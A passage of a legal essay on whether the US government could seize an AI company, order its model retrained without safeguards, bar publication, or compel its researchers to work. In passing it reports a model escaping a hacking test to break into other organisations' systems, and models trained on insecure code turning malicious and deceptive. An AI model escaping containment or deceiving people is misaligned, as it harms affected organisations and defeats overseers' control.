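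In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), six justices held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority explained that platforms make editorial choices when they rank, label and block posts, and that a state may not override those choices to get the balance of views it prefers. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, so this part of *Moody* is guidance, not a final ruling on either law.

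*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies these cases to AI and treats a developer's training decisions as editorial choices. The public seems to agree. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the images, and Google changed the system. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also relies on *Moody*.

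On this view, an order to retrain a model without its limits is compelled speech. The example company has used training to express a judgment about what its model should not do, and the order would make its engineers produce a model that expresses the opposite judgment. FIRE and its allies add that an order to remove a safeguard can restrict a company's speech as well as compel it. They also argue, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), that national security does not lower the standard of scrutiny. The Supreme Court did apply demanding scrutiny in that case, but it still let the government ban a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, so the case does not suggest that a company would win.

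The precedents are less similar to AI training than Barthold suggests. In *303 Creative*, Colorado had conceded that the websites would be original, expressive work, and the government would not concede this about a military model. *Moody* was about posts that people read. A developer that trains a model not to pick targets for a drone is withholding a function as well as expressing its values, and under *Corley* the First Amendment gives weaker protection against a rule aimed at the function.

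### The government as regulator and customer

The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Many law schools kept military recruiters off campus because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. Congress responded with a law that cut off federal funds to a university unless its law school gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools argued that this forced them to support a message they rejected. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that they remained free to criticize the policy. The Court recognized that emails announcing a recruiter's visit were speech, but found them only incidental to giving the recruiter access.

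The Court added that Congress could have required access directly instead of making it a condition of funding, and that judges owe Congress great deference when it legislates to raise and support armies. The government could make much the same argument about the example company, which would have to supply the model but could still criticize the Pentagon as much as it liked. Nobody would mistake a targeting recommendation on a classified network for the company's own opinion.

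This reply works well if officials want an existing model without contractual limits. In Anthropic's case, a Justice Department lawyer told the judge in July that the Pentagon had never asked for "a special model" and only wanted to use the product without Anthropic's outside restrictions (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). A company that must sell what it already makes is in a similar position to a law school that must admit a recruiter.

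*FAIR* is less useful for defending a retraining order. The law schools had to give military recruiters access but did not have to change what they taught. If Congress had made them rewrite their courses to praise the military, the case would have looked much more like *Hurley*. The government also can't dismiss the company's objection merely because the public will never see the retrained model. In *303 Creative*, the designer objected to creating the work, whether or not anyone would think she agreed with it.

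The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to use ideologically neutral models. Barthold opposes almost all regulation of model outputs, but thinks this order might be constitutional because it covers only the government's own systems. The government would not have the same freedom to issue a compulsory order to the example company, because that company is not bidding for a contract.

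What the government wants the model to do would also matter. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone 2026) argues that chatbot answers should be treated like books and conversation, but that an AI agent's actions in the world may not be speech at all. This concession is significant because Tone works for FIRE, which generally favors broad speech protection. The government could therefore more easily defend an order to make a model steer aircraft than an order to make it write propaganda. Many military uses, such as summarizing intercepted messages or recommending a target to an officer, fall between the two.

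### Outputs

Judges have said little about whether a model's answers are speech. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company that ran the chatbot, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

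Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not ready to decide at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without adequately explaining what they had in common. Conway also drew on *Moody*, where Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and lets the AI decide which posts count. The case later settled, so Conway never gave a final answer.

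Barthold calls this reasoning wrong and unworkable. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, but his paintings are protected. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on readers' rights to strike down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. EFF, which filed a brief in *Garcia*, says that a chatbot's answers can reflect the choices of both its creators and its users.

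Scholars who oppose protection focus on the lack of a speaker. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive them. Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that protection should depend on whether the speaker knows what is being said, a test that most chatbot answers would fail. Both arguments would let the government ban chatbots from criticizing the president, which is hard to reconcile with *Lamont*.

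Courts had still given no definitive guidance on the dispute as of July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. The article cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers, some of which may produce rulings. In one of them, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

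In a takeover, whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs matters most if the government shuts down or rewrites a service that the public uses. Millions of people would lose answers they wanted, and under Conway's ruling the company could assert its users' rights as well as its own. If the Pentagon runs its own copy on a classified network, the public can still read everything it could before.

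### Orders not to publish

A government that has taken a model may also want to keep rivals from learning how it works. If it does so by forbidding speech in advance, its order is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers commonly treat his phrase as the test.

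The government has met that test at least once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article in which Howard Morland claimed to explain the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Morland said he had worked from public sources and interviews. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin granted an injunction against the article, reasoning that a nuclear war would end the right to speak. The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

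*The Progressive* is a weak precedent because one trial judge decided it and no higher court reviewed it. The judge also had a statute that covered the exact kind of information at issue, and the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known. Congress has passed no similar secrecy law for AI. *Governing AI R&D* said in 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power, so the government would struggle to justify a ban on research papers. The government's evidence has improved since then. Tone describes an OpenAI model that escaped a test of its hacking abilities, reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems. A judge would take that seriously, but it is still far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

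A licensing rule for model releases would be easier to defend than a ban. *Governing AI R&D* argues that even if models are speech, such a rule could survive a First Amendment challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and required the government to justify each refusal. The paper favors restricting dangerous models, but the safeguards it lists come from established law.

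### Three orders to the example company

A government order to hand over a copy of the example company's weights raises the weakest speech claim, because the company can still say everything it said before and its engineers don't have to create anything. Even if weights are expression, the government can often obtain expressive material without violating the First Amendment. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs. A warrant protects against abuse in ways that a military order may not, but the case shows that a company isn't immune just because it holds expressive material.

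The company's best argument is that it never published the weights, and that the government is making it contribute to uses it condemns. The *FAIR* decision largely answers this argument, since the company can still condemn those uses publicly. A judge would probably apply no special First Amendment scrutiny to the order, or at most intermediate scrutiny. If officials chose the company because of its public criticism, it could bring a retaliation claim, as Anthropic did.

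This result is a problem for the company because copying is what it most urgently needs a court to stop. It would have to base its request for an injunction mainly on the lack of a valid statute, and could not count on the rule that even a brief loss of free speech is irreparable harm.

An order to retrain the model would raise a much stronger First Amendment claim. If the order changed what the model says, or what it refuses to discuss, a judge should probably apply strict scrutiny. If it changed only how the model performs a physical task, intermediate scrutiny is more likely. Officials may find it hard to limit an order's effects to the physical task. *Governing AI R&D* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Retraining a model to stop refusing one kind of military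 request could likewise change what it says about other subjects.

Under strict scrutiny, the government would probably have a compelling interest in effective weapons and intelligence. It would have more trouble showing that an order to retrain the company's model was narrowly tailored, because it could instead buy another model, pay willing engineers to build one, or take a copy of the company's model and have its own engineers retrain it. Retraining a copy would be slower and might work badly without the company's help, but it wouldn't require anyone at the company to express anything. A well-advised government would therefore seek a copy rather than order the company to retrain its model.

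Finally, suppose the government orders the company to publish nothing about its models. If the order covers research papers, blog posts and criticism of the government, it is a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet something close to Stewart's test. The government would almost certainly fail, because most of what an AI company publishes could not cause a catastrophe. An order limited to the weights would probably get intermediate scrutiny and could well survive. It would also affect the example company little, since the company already keeps its weights secret.

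The hardest case is an order that covers only a few technical papers, such as one describing a training method that makes models much better at hacking. The papers are speech under *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and the order would restrict them because of their ideas. To win, the government would need specific evidence that publication would lead to serious harm very soon. It would also need to show that the order could still prevent that harm, which it could not do if a competitor had already published the same method.

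## Whether AI researchers could be made to work for the government

A government that has a copy of a model still needs people who know how to retrain it, and it cannot seize people as it might seize a company's offices and shares. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would be an obstacle to keeping them against their will. The ban applies to private employers as well as government officials, and it covers forced labor even when the workers are well paid.

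### The right to quit

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can sue a worker who breaks a contract, but a state cannot use criminal punishment to make the worker perform it. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, signed a contract in December 1907 to work for a year at $12 a month and took a $15 advance. He left after a little more than a month and did not repay the money. Under Alabama law that was enough to convict him of fraud, and a rule of evidence stopped him from testifying about his intentions. He was sentenced to a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labor if he didn't pay. The Court struck down the law.

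The amendment's wording also allowed a narrower reading. Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, points out that servitude might count as involuntary only if a person entered it unwillingly, which would make a signed contract binding. The Supreme Court instead protected the right to leave at any time. It explained why in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), which struck down a similar Florida law. Justice Jackson wrote that workers' general defense against bad pay and harsh treatment is "the right to change employers", because an employer who can stop people from leaving has little reason to treat them better.

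An engineer at the example company who had promised to stay for four years could therefore still leave. The company might sue for damages or reclaim a signing bonus, but neither it nor the government could have the engineer jailed for leaving.

Pressure to stay in a job is not always involuntary servitude, though. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day and eventually for no pay. The Court held that the federal crime of involuntary servitude requires physical force, legal coercion or a threat of one of them, so psychological pressure alone is not enough. Pope notes that Congress later created a broader forced-labor crime that also covers threats of serious nonphysical harm. Under either rule, it is lawful to offer researchers a large bonus for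 staying but not to threaten them with prison for leaving.

### Duties owed to the government

The Thirteenth Amendment makes an exception for criminal punishment, and courts have added others. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required men aged 21 to 44 to work on local roads for six ten-hour days a year. A man could send a substitute or pay $3 instead, but if he did none of these, he could go to jail for 30 days. The Court reasoned that governments had demanded roadwork for centuries, and that the amendment was not meant to end duties people owe the state, such as jury and military service.

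In *Butler*, the Supreme Court also rejected the argument that the state had taken the men's labor as property without paying for it. If Congress lawfully drafted an engineer who earns $2 million a year, the engineer probably could not claim the difference between that salary and a soldier's pay.

Military service is the exception that matters most for AI researchers. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the First World War draft under Congress's power to raise armies. It dismissed the Thirteenth Amendment objection in a single sentence, calling it "refuted by its mere statement". Lawfare describes the opinion as disjointed and says it gave little credence to serious objections about the states' control of their militias. But no later decision has weakened its result.

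That sentence referred to a war declared by Congress, which leaves only a little room to argue about a peacetime draft. Congress drafted men before Pearl Harbor and during the undeclared wars in Korea and Vietnam, and in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court called the power to conscript "beyond question". Justice Douglas dissented because he wanted the Court to hear argument on whether a draft requires a declaration of war.

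### Drafting researchers into the military

The president cannot draft anyone today, because Congress let the power to induct people expire in 1973. Men still have to register, but a new draft would require a new statute. Congress would also have to change who is eligible, since registration is aimed at men under 26 and does not cover women or people on temporary work visas.

Congress has drafted people for their skills before. In 1950, when the military was short of doctors for the Korean War, Congress authorized a special draft of doctors, dentists and related specialists up to age 50. The government first called men it had trained during the Second World War, or had excused from fighting in that war so that they could study, if they had then served little or not at all. A federal appeals court upheld the law in *Bertelsen v. Cooney* (1954). Selective Service still keeps a standby plan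 for drafting health workers, which it could use only if Congress approved.

One of the drafted doctors, Stanley Orloff, refused to tell the army whether he had belonged to organizations it considered subversive. The army would not make him an officer, and he sued for his release. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court agreed that the army had to use doctors drafted under the special law for medical work. But the Court would not review his particular duties or order his discharge, because "judges are not given the task of running the Army." A drafted AI researcher could probably insist on technical work but not choose the project. A researcher who resigned over autonomous weapons could be ordered to work on them unless they qualified under the narrow rules for conscientious objectors.

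The best argument against extending the precedent is that the doctors treated soldiers, whereas researchers at a seized company might spend most of their time on a product for the public. If Congress put them in uniform and sent them back to their old jobs improving a commercial chatbot, a judge could decide that the military label was a pretext. The doctor draft was also fairer in one way, because the first men called had already benefited from government training or a deferment, and few AI researchers have had that kind of help. Still, a draft that assigned researchers to a real military unit and applied to everyone with the relevant skills would very probably be constitutional.

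Congress would face a stronger constitutional challenge if it drafted only people who had resigned from the example company. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Officials could not use a general draft to punish those people either. After David Gutknecht left his draft papers at the feet of a federal marshal in a protest against the Vietnam War, his draft board moved up his induction. In *Gutknecht v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorized the use of early induction as a punishment.

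### Civilian service

Congress could instead try to assign researchers to civilian jobs. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in 1944 and again in 1945, when the country was fully at war. The House passed a bill that would have let the government keep men aged 18 to 45 in essential jobs or move them into such jobs. The Senate weakened the bill, then voted down the final compromise 46 to 29 in April 1945.

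Supporters of compulsory civilian service could cite *Butler*'s principle that people owe the state some labor, and *Heflin v. Sanford* (1944), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a conscientious objector who refused unpaid civilian work. The *Heflin* court held that the Thirteenth Amendment does not apply when the government lawfully calls on people to meet a public need, which, read broadly, would cover almost any job.

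But Heflin's civilian work was a substitute for military service, and Butler owed six days of roadwork a year, which he could have avoided by paying $3. Nobody has a traditional duty to train models for the state, and an assignment lasting years would look much more like servitude than Butler's roadwork did. The government's argument would be weaker still if the researchers had to work for a company whose profits went to private shareholders. Courts might well uphold a short period of paid civilian service in a declared war for national survival, but probably not in peacetime.

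The failure of Roosevelt's plan would count against a president who tried to assign civilians to jobs without a statute, just as a 1947 vote in Congress counted against Truman in the steel case. It does not show that the plan was unconstitutional, because Congress can reject a bill for political reasons.

### Banning people from leaving a seized company

The government could let researchers keep their current jobs and pay but forbid them to quit while it is in charge. Although this sounds like the mildest of the three options, it is the weakest legally because it is closest to what *Bailey* prohibits.

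The government's best precedent is *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld laws that let officials arrest deserting merchant seamen and return them to their ship. A government lawyer would argue that a key researcher who leaves during an emergency endangers others much as a deserting sailor does. But the Court relied on centuries of special rules for sailors, and there is no such history for office workers. Congress abolished imprisonment for desertion from merchant ships in 1915.

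Congress also protected the right to quit when it gave the government power over strikes. The 1943 law Roosevelt used to seize plants made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant, but not merely to stop working there. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 likewise states that it does not require anyone to work without consent.

President Truman wanted to go further. He seized the railroads in May 1946 to prevent a strike, but two unions struck anyway. On May 25, Truman (1946) asked Congress for power to draft "all workers who are on strike against their Government". He also wanted strikers to lose their seniority, and union leaders and employers who broke the new law to face criminal penalties. He learned during the speech that the strike was over. The House still passed the bill, but the Senate defeated it, according to the National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions*. Papers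 Past's *Great Handicaps*, a newspaper report from that June, says that the Senate had "emasculated" the plan and that Truman was still asking for it.

Truman's proposal to draft strikers into the army was in effect a ban on quitting. Using the draft might have helped him in court, since the power to draft soldiers is so broad. But his purpose was to end a strike, and the army did not otherwise need the strikers. A plan to draft the example company's staff as soon as they resigned would have the same weakness.

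Courts treat strikes differently from resignations. Annenberg Classroom's *Striking Workers Can Be Made To Return To Work* describes a 1949 case in which the Supreme Court allowed orders against strikers because each remained free to quit. Two years earlier, in *United States v. United Mine Workers*, the Court had upheld contempt penalties against a union over a strike in coal mines that the government had seized. If the example company's researchers walked out but planned to return once the officers left, a judge might order them back to work. They could still quit for good instead.

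### Persuading people to stay

The government could offer researchers more money to stay. Offering 1,000 researchers $2 million each to stay for a year would cost $2 billion, or 0.4% of the example company's $500 billion value. If officials left the company's payroll in place, as Truman did at the steel mills, they could argue that federal pay limits did not apply. The bonuses would also make up for some of the researchers' losses if the takeover made their stock options worthless.

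Moving the researchers into government jobs would be much slower. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Pay ceilings and rules about owning stock deter people at AI companies from taking government jobs. A top secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year, and only citizens can get one. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens, so classifying all of the company's work would shut out some of the people the government had hoped to keep.

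LawAI recommends recruiting a reserve corps of experts and completing their security clearances in advance. This avoids the constitutional problem because the members volunteer. The Army took a small step in that direction in 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as reserve officers. Reservists have agreed that the government may call them up, so they cannot decline such an order as they could a job offer.

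Officials can also use clearances and visas to steer people toward favored companies. jhallard suggests the government could require clearances for some AI work and exempt cooperative labs, or process visas faster for those labs' employees. The Constitution does little to protect a company from losing staff to a competitor that the government treats better, unless the company can show that officials were punishing it for its speech.

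Immigration law already puts pressure on some employees. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Applying this rule normally is not forced labor, because a competitor can sponsor the worker. However, the government could break the law by threatening to deport a researcher for leaving a particular company. In *Kozminski*, the Supreme Court said that threatening an immigrant with deportation might count as legal coercion, and the newer forced-labor law specifically covers threats to abuse the legal process. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute other federal officials, so the researcher would probably have to ask a judge to stop them.

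### What departing staff may say and where they may work

The government has more power over what former employees reveal than over whether they leave. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After resigning, he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, the Supreme Court let it take his profits in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) and upheld an order that he submit future writing about the agency for review. Three justices dissented, objecting that no statute authorized such a remedy.

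*Snepp* would help the government with employees who stay and sign a similar agreement in return for access to classified work. It would not help much with those who leave at once, because they signed agreements only with the company. Officials who control the company could enforce those agreements, but ordinary confidentiality terms protect the company's secrets and do not give the government a lifelong right to review everything a former engineer writes.

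Trade secret law applies even to people who have signed no agreement. A researcher who takes training code to a rival can face a lawsuit or prosecution. But under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. California also protects people who change jobs by refusing to enforce non-compete agreements. The distinction between taking secrets and merely knowing things is difficult to apply in AI, where an employee's most valuable knowledge may be that a particular experiment failed.

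Letting researchers quit but banning them from working for any other AI developer might still violate the Thirteenth Amendment. Pope argues that the amendment protects the right to change employers as well as the right to quit, because a worker whose only alternative is to give up gainful work may have to stay. In *Shaw v. Fisher* (1920), a South Carolina court held that making a new employer liable for hiring someone else's worker conflicted with the amendment. But Pope concedes that courts have no settled test for such claims. Courts would probably strike down a ban meant to keep people at a seized company, but they might uphold a short restriction on a few people with access to military secrets.

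The government can more easily restrict researchers from taking foreign jobs. Export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so a researcher can break them by explaining controlled technology to a foreign employer, or even to a foreign colleague in the United States. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that officials could use these rules and IEEPA to stop companies from moving model weights and other intellectual property abroad, without a new act of Congress. Export rules mostly exempt information that is already public. A rule that stopped researchers from discussing their own ideas would raise the same free speech problems as a publication ban.

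Export law can sometimes prohibit people from doing certain work, as well as from exporting technology. In 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a license. But Congress limited this power to activities connected with particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. The government could plausibly use it against a researcher who joined a Chinese military laboratory. Using it against one who joined a startup in London and took no controlled technology would be hard to justify.

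People who held certain intelligence jobs face stricter limits. Congress bars them from working for foreign governments for 30 months, and permanently for countries such as China and Russia. Those limits do not cover private AI researchers, but Congress could probably write a similar rule for people who accept classified AI work in the future.

### One thousand resignations

Suppose 1,000 of the example company's 4,000 employees resign on the Monday that officers arrive. If the seizure is lawful, the new managers can collect those employees' laptops, close their accounts and remind them of their confidentiality agreements. They can also warn everyone about export rules and offer bonuses to anyone who reconsiders. If there is evidence that someone copied the training code, the managers can ask a judge that day to order its return, and prosecutors can open an investigation.

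Government officers cannot make employees keep working by locking them in, threatening to arrest them for leaving, or withholding wages they have already earned. A compulsory order for the company's model would bind only the company. If the company missed a deadline because nobody was left who could do the work, its managers would have a good defense against a charge of willful refusal.

Suppose about 200 of those who leave hold work visas, so that leaving starts their 60-day grace period. Officials could let that period run without a new statute, but rival labs would probably try to file new petitions within days. If the immigration service suddenly stopped approving petitions for these 200 people alone, they could argue that it was using the law to force them back to their jobs.

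The president would need an act of Congress to force researchers who had left to return. A draft based on skill would have the best chance in court, but Congress would have to set the age limits, decide whether to include women and immigrants, and create a way to identify AI researchers. Congress would also have to authorize any period of compulsory civilian service, a general ban on joining foreign AI companies, or a duty of secrecy on people who had never agreed to one.

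Even a quick vote might come too late to prevent the damage. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to be the first to leave a coerced lab. They are the people the government would most need if it wanted to remove a model's refusals without damaging the rest of the model. A drafted researcher who disobeyed an order could be court-martialed, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that one who ran every requested experiment had deliberately withheld his best idea.

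## What a valid statute for federal control would need

Congress could authorize most of a takeover, and it has passed a similar law before. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let President Roosevelt seize plants and mines that strikes had shut down. Roosevelt said he would have signed the seizure provisions, but he vetoed the bill over its rules on strike votes. Congress overrode the veto the same day.

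Before seizing a plant under the act, the president had to investigate and then proclaim three findings: that a labor dispute had interrupted work there, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that a seizure was necessary to keep the plant running. Wages and conditions stayed the same unless the War Labor Board approved a change. The government had to return each plant within 60 days after production recovered. Once the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, the government could not seize any more plants, and it had six months to stop operating those it held. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the government returned the coal mines to their owners on June 30, 1947.

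A law for AI companies could follow the same pattern. It would need more detail than a law for seizing mines, because officers who take over an AI company could copy its models.

### The power and the trigger

Any federal law has to rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. A law aimed at the example company could rest on the power to support the armed forces or to regulate interstate commerce. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on guns near schools, partly because nothing in the law tied the guns to interstate commerce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill in the House of Representatives, uses the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" in most of its key definitions, apparently to avoid the same problem. The Court held in *Woods v. Miller* (1948) that a law can be valid even if Congress names the wrong power.

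The trigger is harder to write. Congress could let the president seize an AI company only after finding that the company had refused a compulsory order for a specific military purpose, that no other supplier could meet the need within 90 days, and that access on the company's usual terms would not be enough. A judge could check the first finding easily and the second with some effort. If Congress instead let the president act whenever the president thought it necessary, a court might refuse to review the decision, as one did with the telephone takeover of 1918.

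A trigger also helps with the nondelegation rule, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to the president without guidance. In the leading recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld a program that Congress had created to support phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect the money from phone companies but let the agency set the amount. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the power it delegates, and the majority thought Congress had done so by requiring contributions "sufficient" for the listed purposes.

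This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down laws for lack of guidance in only two cases, both in 1935. In one of them, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but never said when a ban was appropriate. A law that let the president "take possession of any AI company" would have the same defect. Adding "in the public interest" might save it, since the Court accepted that standard for radio licenses in 1943. But the Court expects more guidance when the power is greater. Three justices also dissented in *Consumers' Research* because they wanted a stricter rule, so a drafter who wants the law to last would include the specific findings.

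### Words for copying and retraining

The 1943 act covered any "plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of useful articles. In December 1944 the army used it to seize stores and warehouses of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied the War Labor Board. A federal judge in Chicago ruled that selling goods was not producing them, so the act did not apply. An appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The army then returned the property, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without deciding who was right.

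An AI developer would raise the same kind of objection to an old word like "plant", and judges want clear authority for something as drastic as a takeover. Permission to occupy an office does not obviously include permission to copy everything on its computers, so a new statute should say separately whether officers may occupy the offices, copy the weights, run the copy and alter it.

Drafters could borrow language from the FRONTIER Act, which defines model weights and extends an order against one model to versions made by fine-tuning or merging it, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Similar language in a takeover law could define what the government has to give up when its control ends, since returning the building would mean little if the Pentagon kept a model built from the company's weights.

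The statute should leave any retraining to government engineers or willing contractors. If Congress ordered the company's own staff to remove a model's refusals, the company would claim compelled speech. The statute should also repeat the rule in the 1943 act that nobody commits a crime merely by stopping work. If Congress left out these limits, a court would probably strike down only the offending command, but the litigation might delay the government by months. A clause forbidding officials to favor political viewpoints in the company's public chatbot would prevent another lawsuit.

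### Hearings and judges

The FRONTIER Act doesn't authorize a takeover, but it has the most detailed emergency procedure of the current proposals. The July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this by explaining in writing why the danger was too close to wait. The developer could then ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and issue a decision within 30 days. The secretary would also have to share the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

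The bill's weak point is that no court could review a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, until the secretary had made it final. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself or the secretary's authority violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether that exception covers a developer who accepts that the law is constitutional but claims that officials used it to punish criticism. Since *Webster v. Doe*, courts have required very clear wording before concluding that Congress barred constitutional claims, so they would probably hear this one.

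"Imminent" is also broader than it sounds. The bill's definition covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

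Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in a draft bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court first, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available.

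Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and argues that the government should take a model down first and litigate later.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about blocking, because the developer can switch a wrongly blocked model back on, though it will have lost some money and perhaps some customers. Nobody can reliably undo copying, so the case for going to a judge first is much stronger there. A takeover law could let officers immediately secure the building and stop anyone from deleting files, but forbid them to copy the weights until a judge had heard both sides, perhaps within 72 hours. In a real emergency, it could allow engineers to inspect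 the model on the company's own machines before the hearing.

Even if the statute had no hearing clause, the company could still demand notice and a chance to respond, as Ralls did over its wind farms, but it might get them too late to make a difference.

### Paying the owners

A takeover law does not strictly need a compensation clause. In the early 1970s, several railroads in the Northeast were bankrupt, and Congress ordered their rail property transferred to a new company, Conrail, mostly in exchange for Conrail's securities. Creditors objected that the securities might be worth too little. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had not withdrawn the owners' right to sue the government under the Tucker Act for any shortfall.

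The same answer would be available for the example company, but it would leave the owners waiting years for something like $400 billion. Congress would do better to require an early deposit, appropriate money for it and name a court to set the final price. It must not bar the owners from suing for the rest, because that would give a judge a good reason to stop the takeover instead of leaving the owners to seek payment.

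The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no compensation clause. The omission is defensible because suspending a model is regulation, and the government would not acquire the model.

### Who would run the company

Someone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant authority is an "officer of the United States", as the Supreme Court explained in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). The president must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a more senior official's supervision.

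A federal manager who made the final decisions on what the example company builds and sells would need Senate confirmation. If the manager answered to the defense secretary, who could reverse any decision, Congress could let the secretary make the appointment. If the manager were appointed improperly, the company could challenge every important decision the manager made. The company's own executives could stay on as long as federal officials kept control. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also approved a private company's role in running the phone fund, because the agency made the actual decisions.

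The FRONTIER Act devotes only one line, in its definitions, to creating the office that would write most of its rules, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary without a Senate vote. This appointment is probably valid if the secretary can overrule the under secretary's regulations, and the bill would be safer if it explicitly gave the secretary that power.

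Many supporters of public control would not want the president to have it. They might prefer an independent board whose members the president could fire only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. Six justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A board that seized and ran a company would be doing this.

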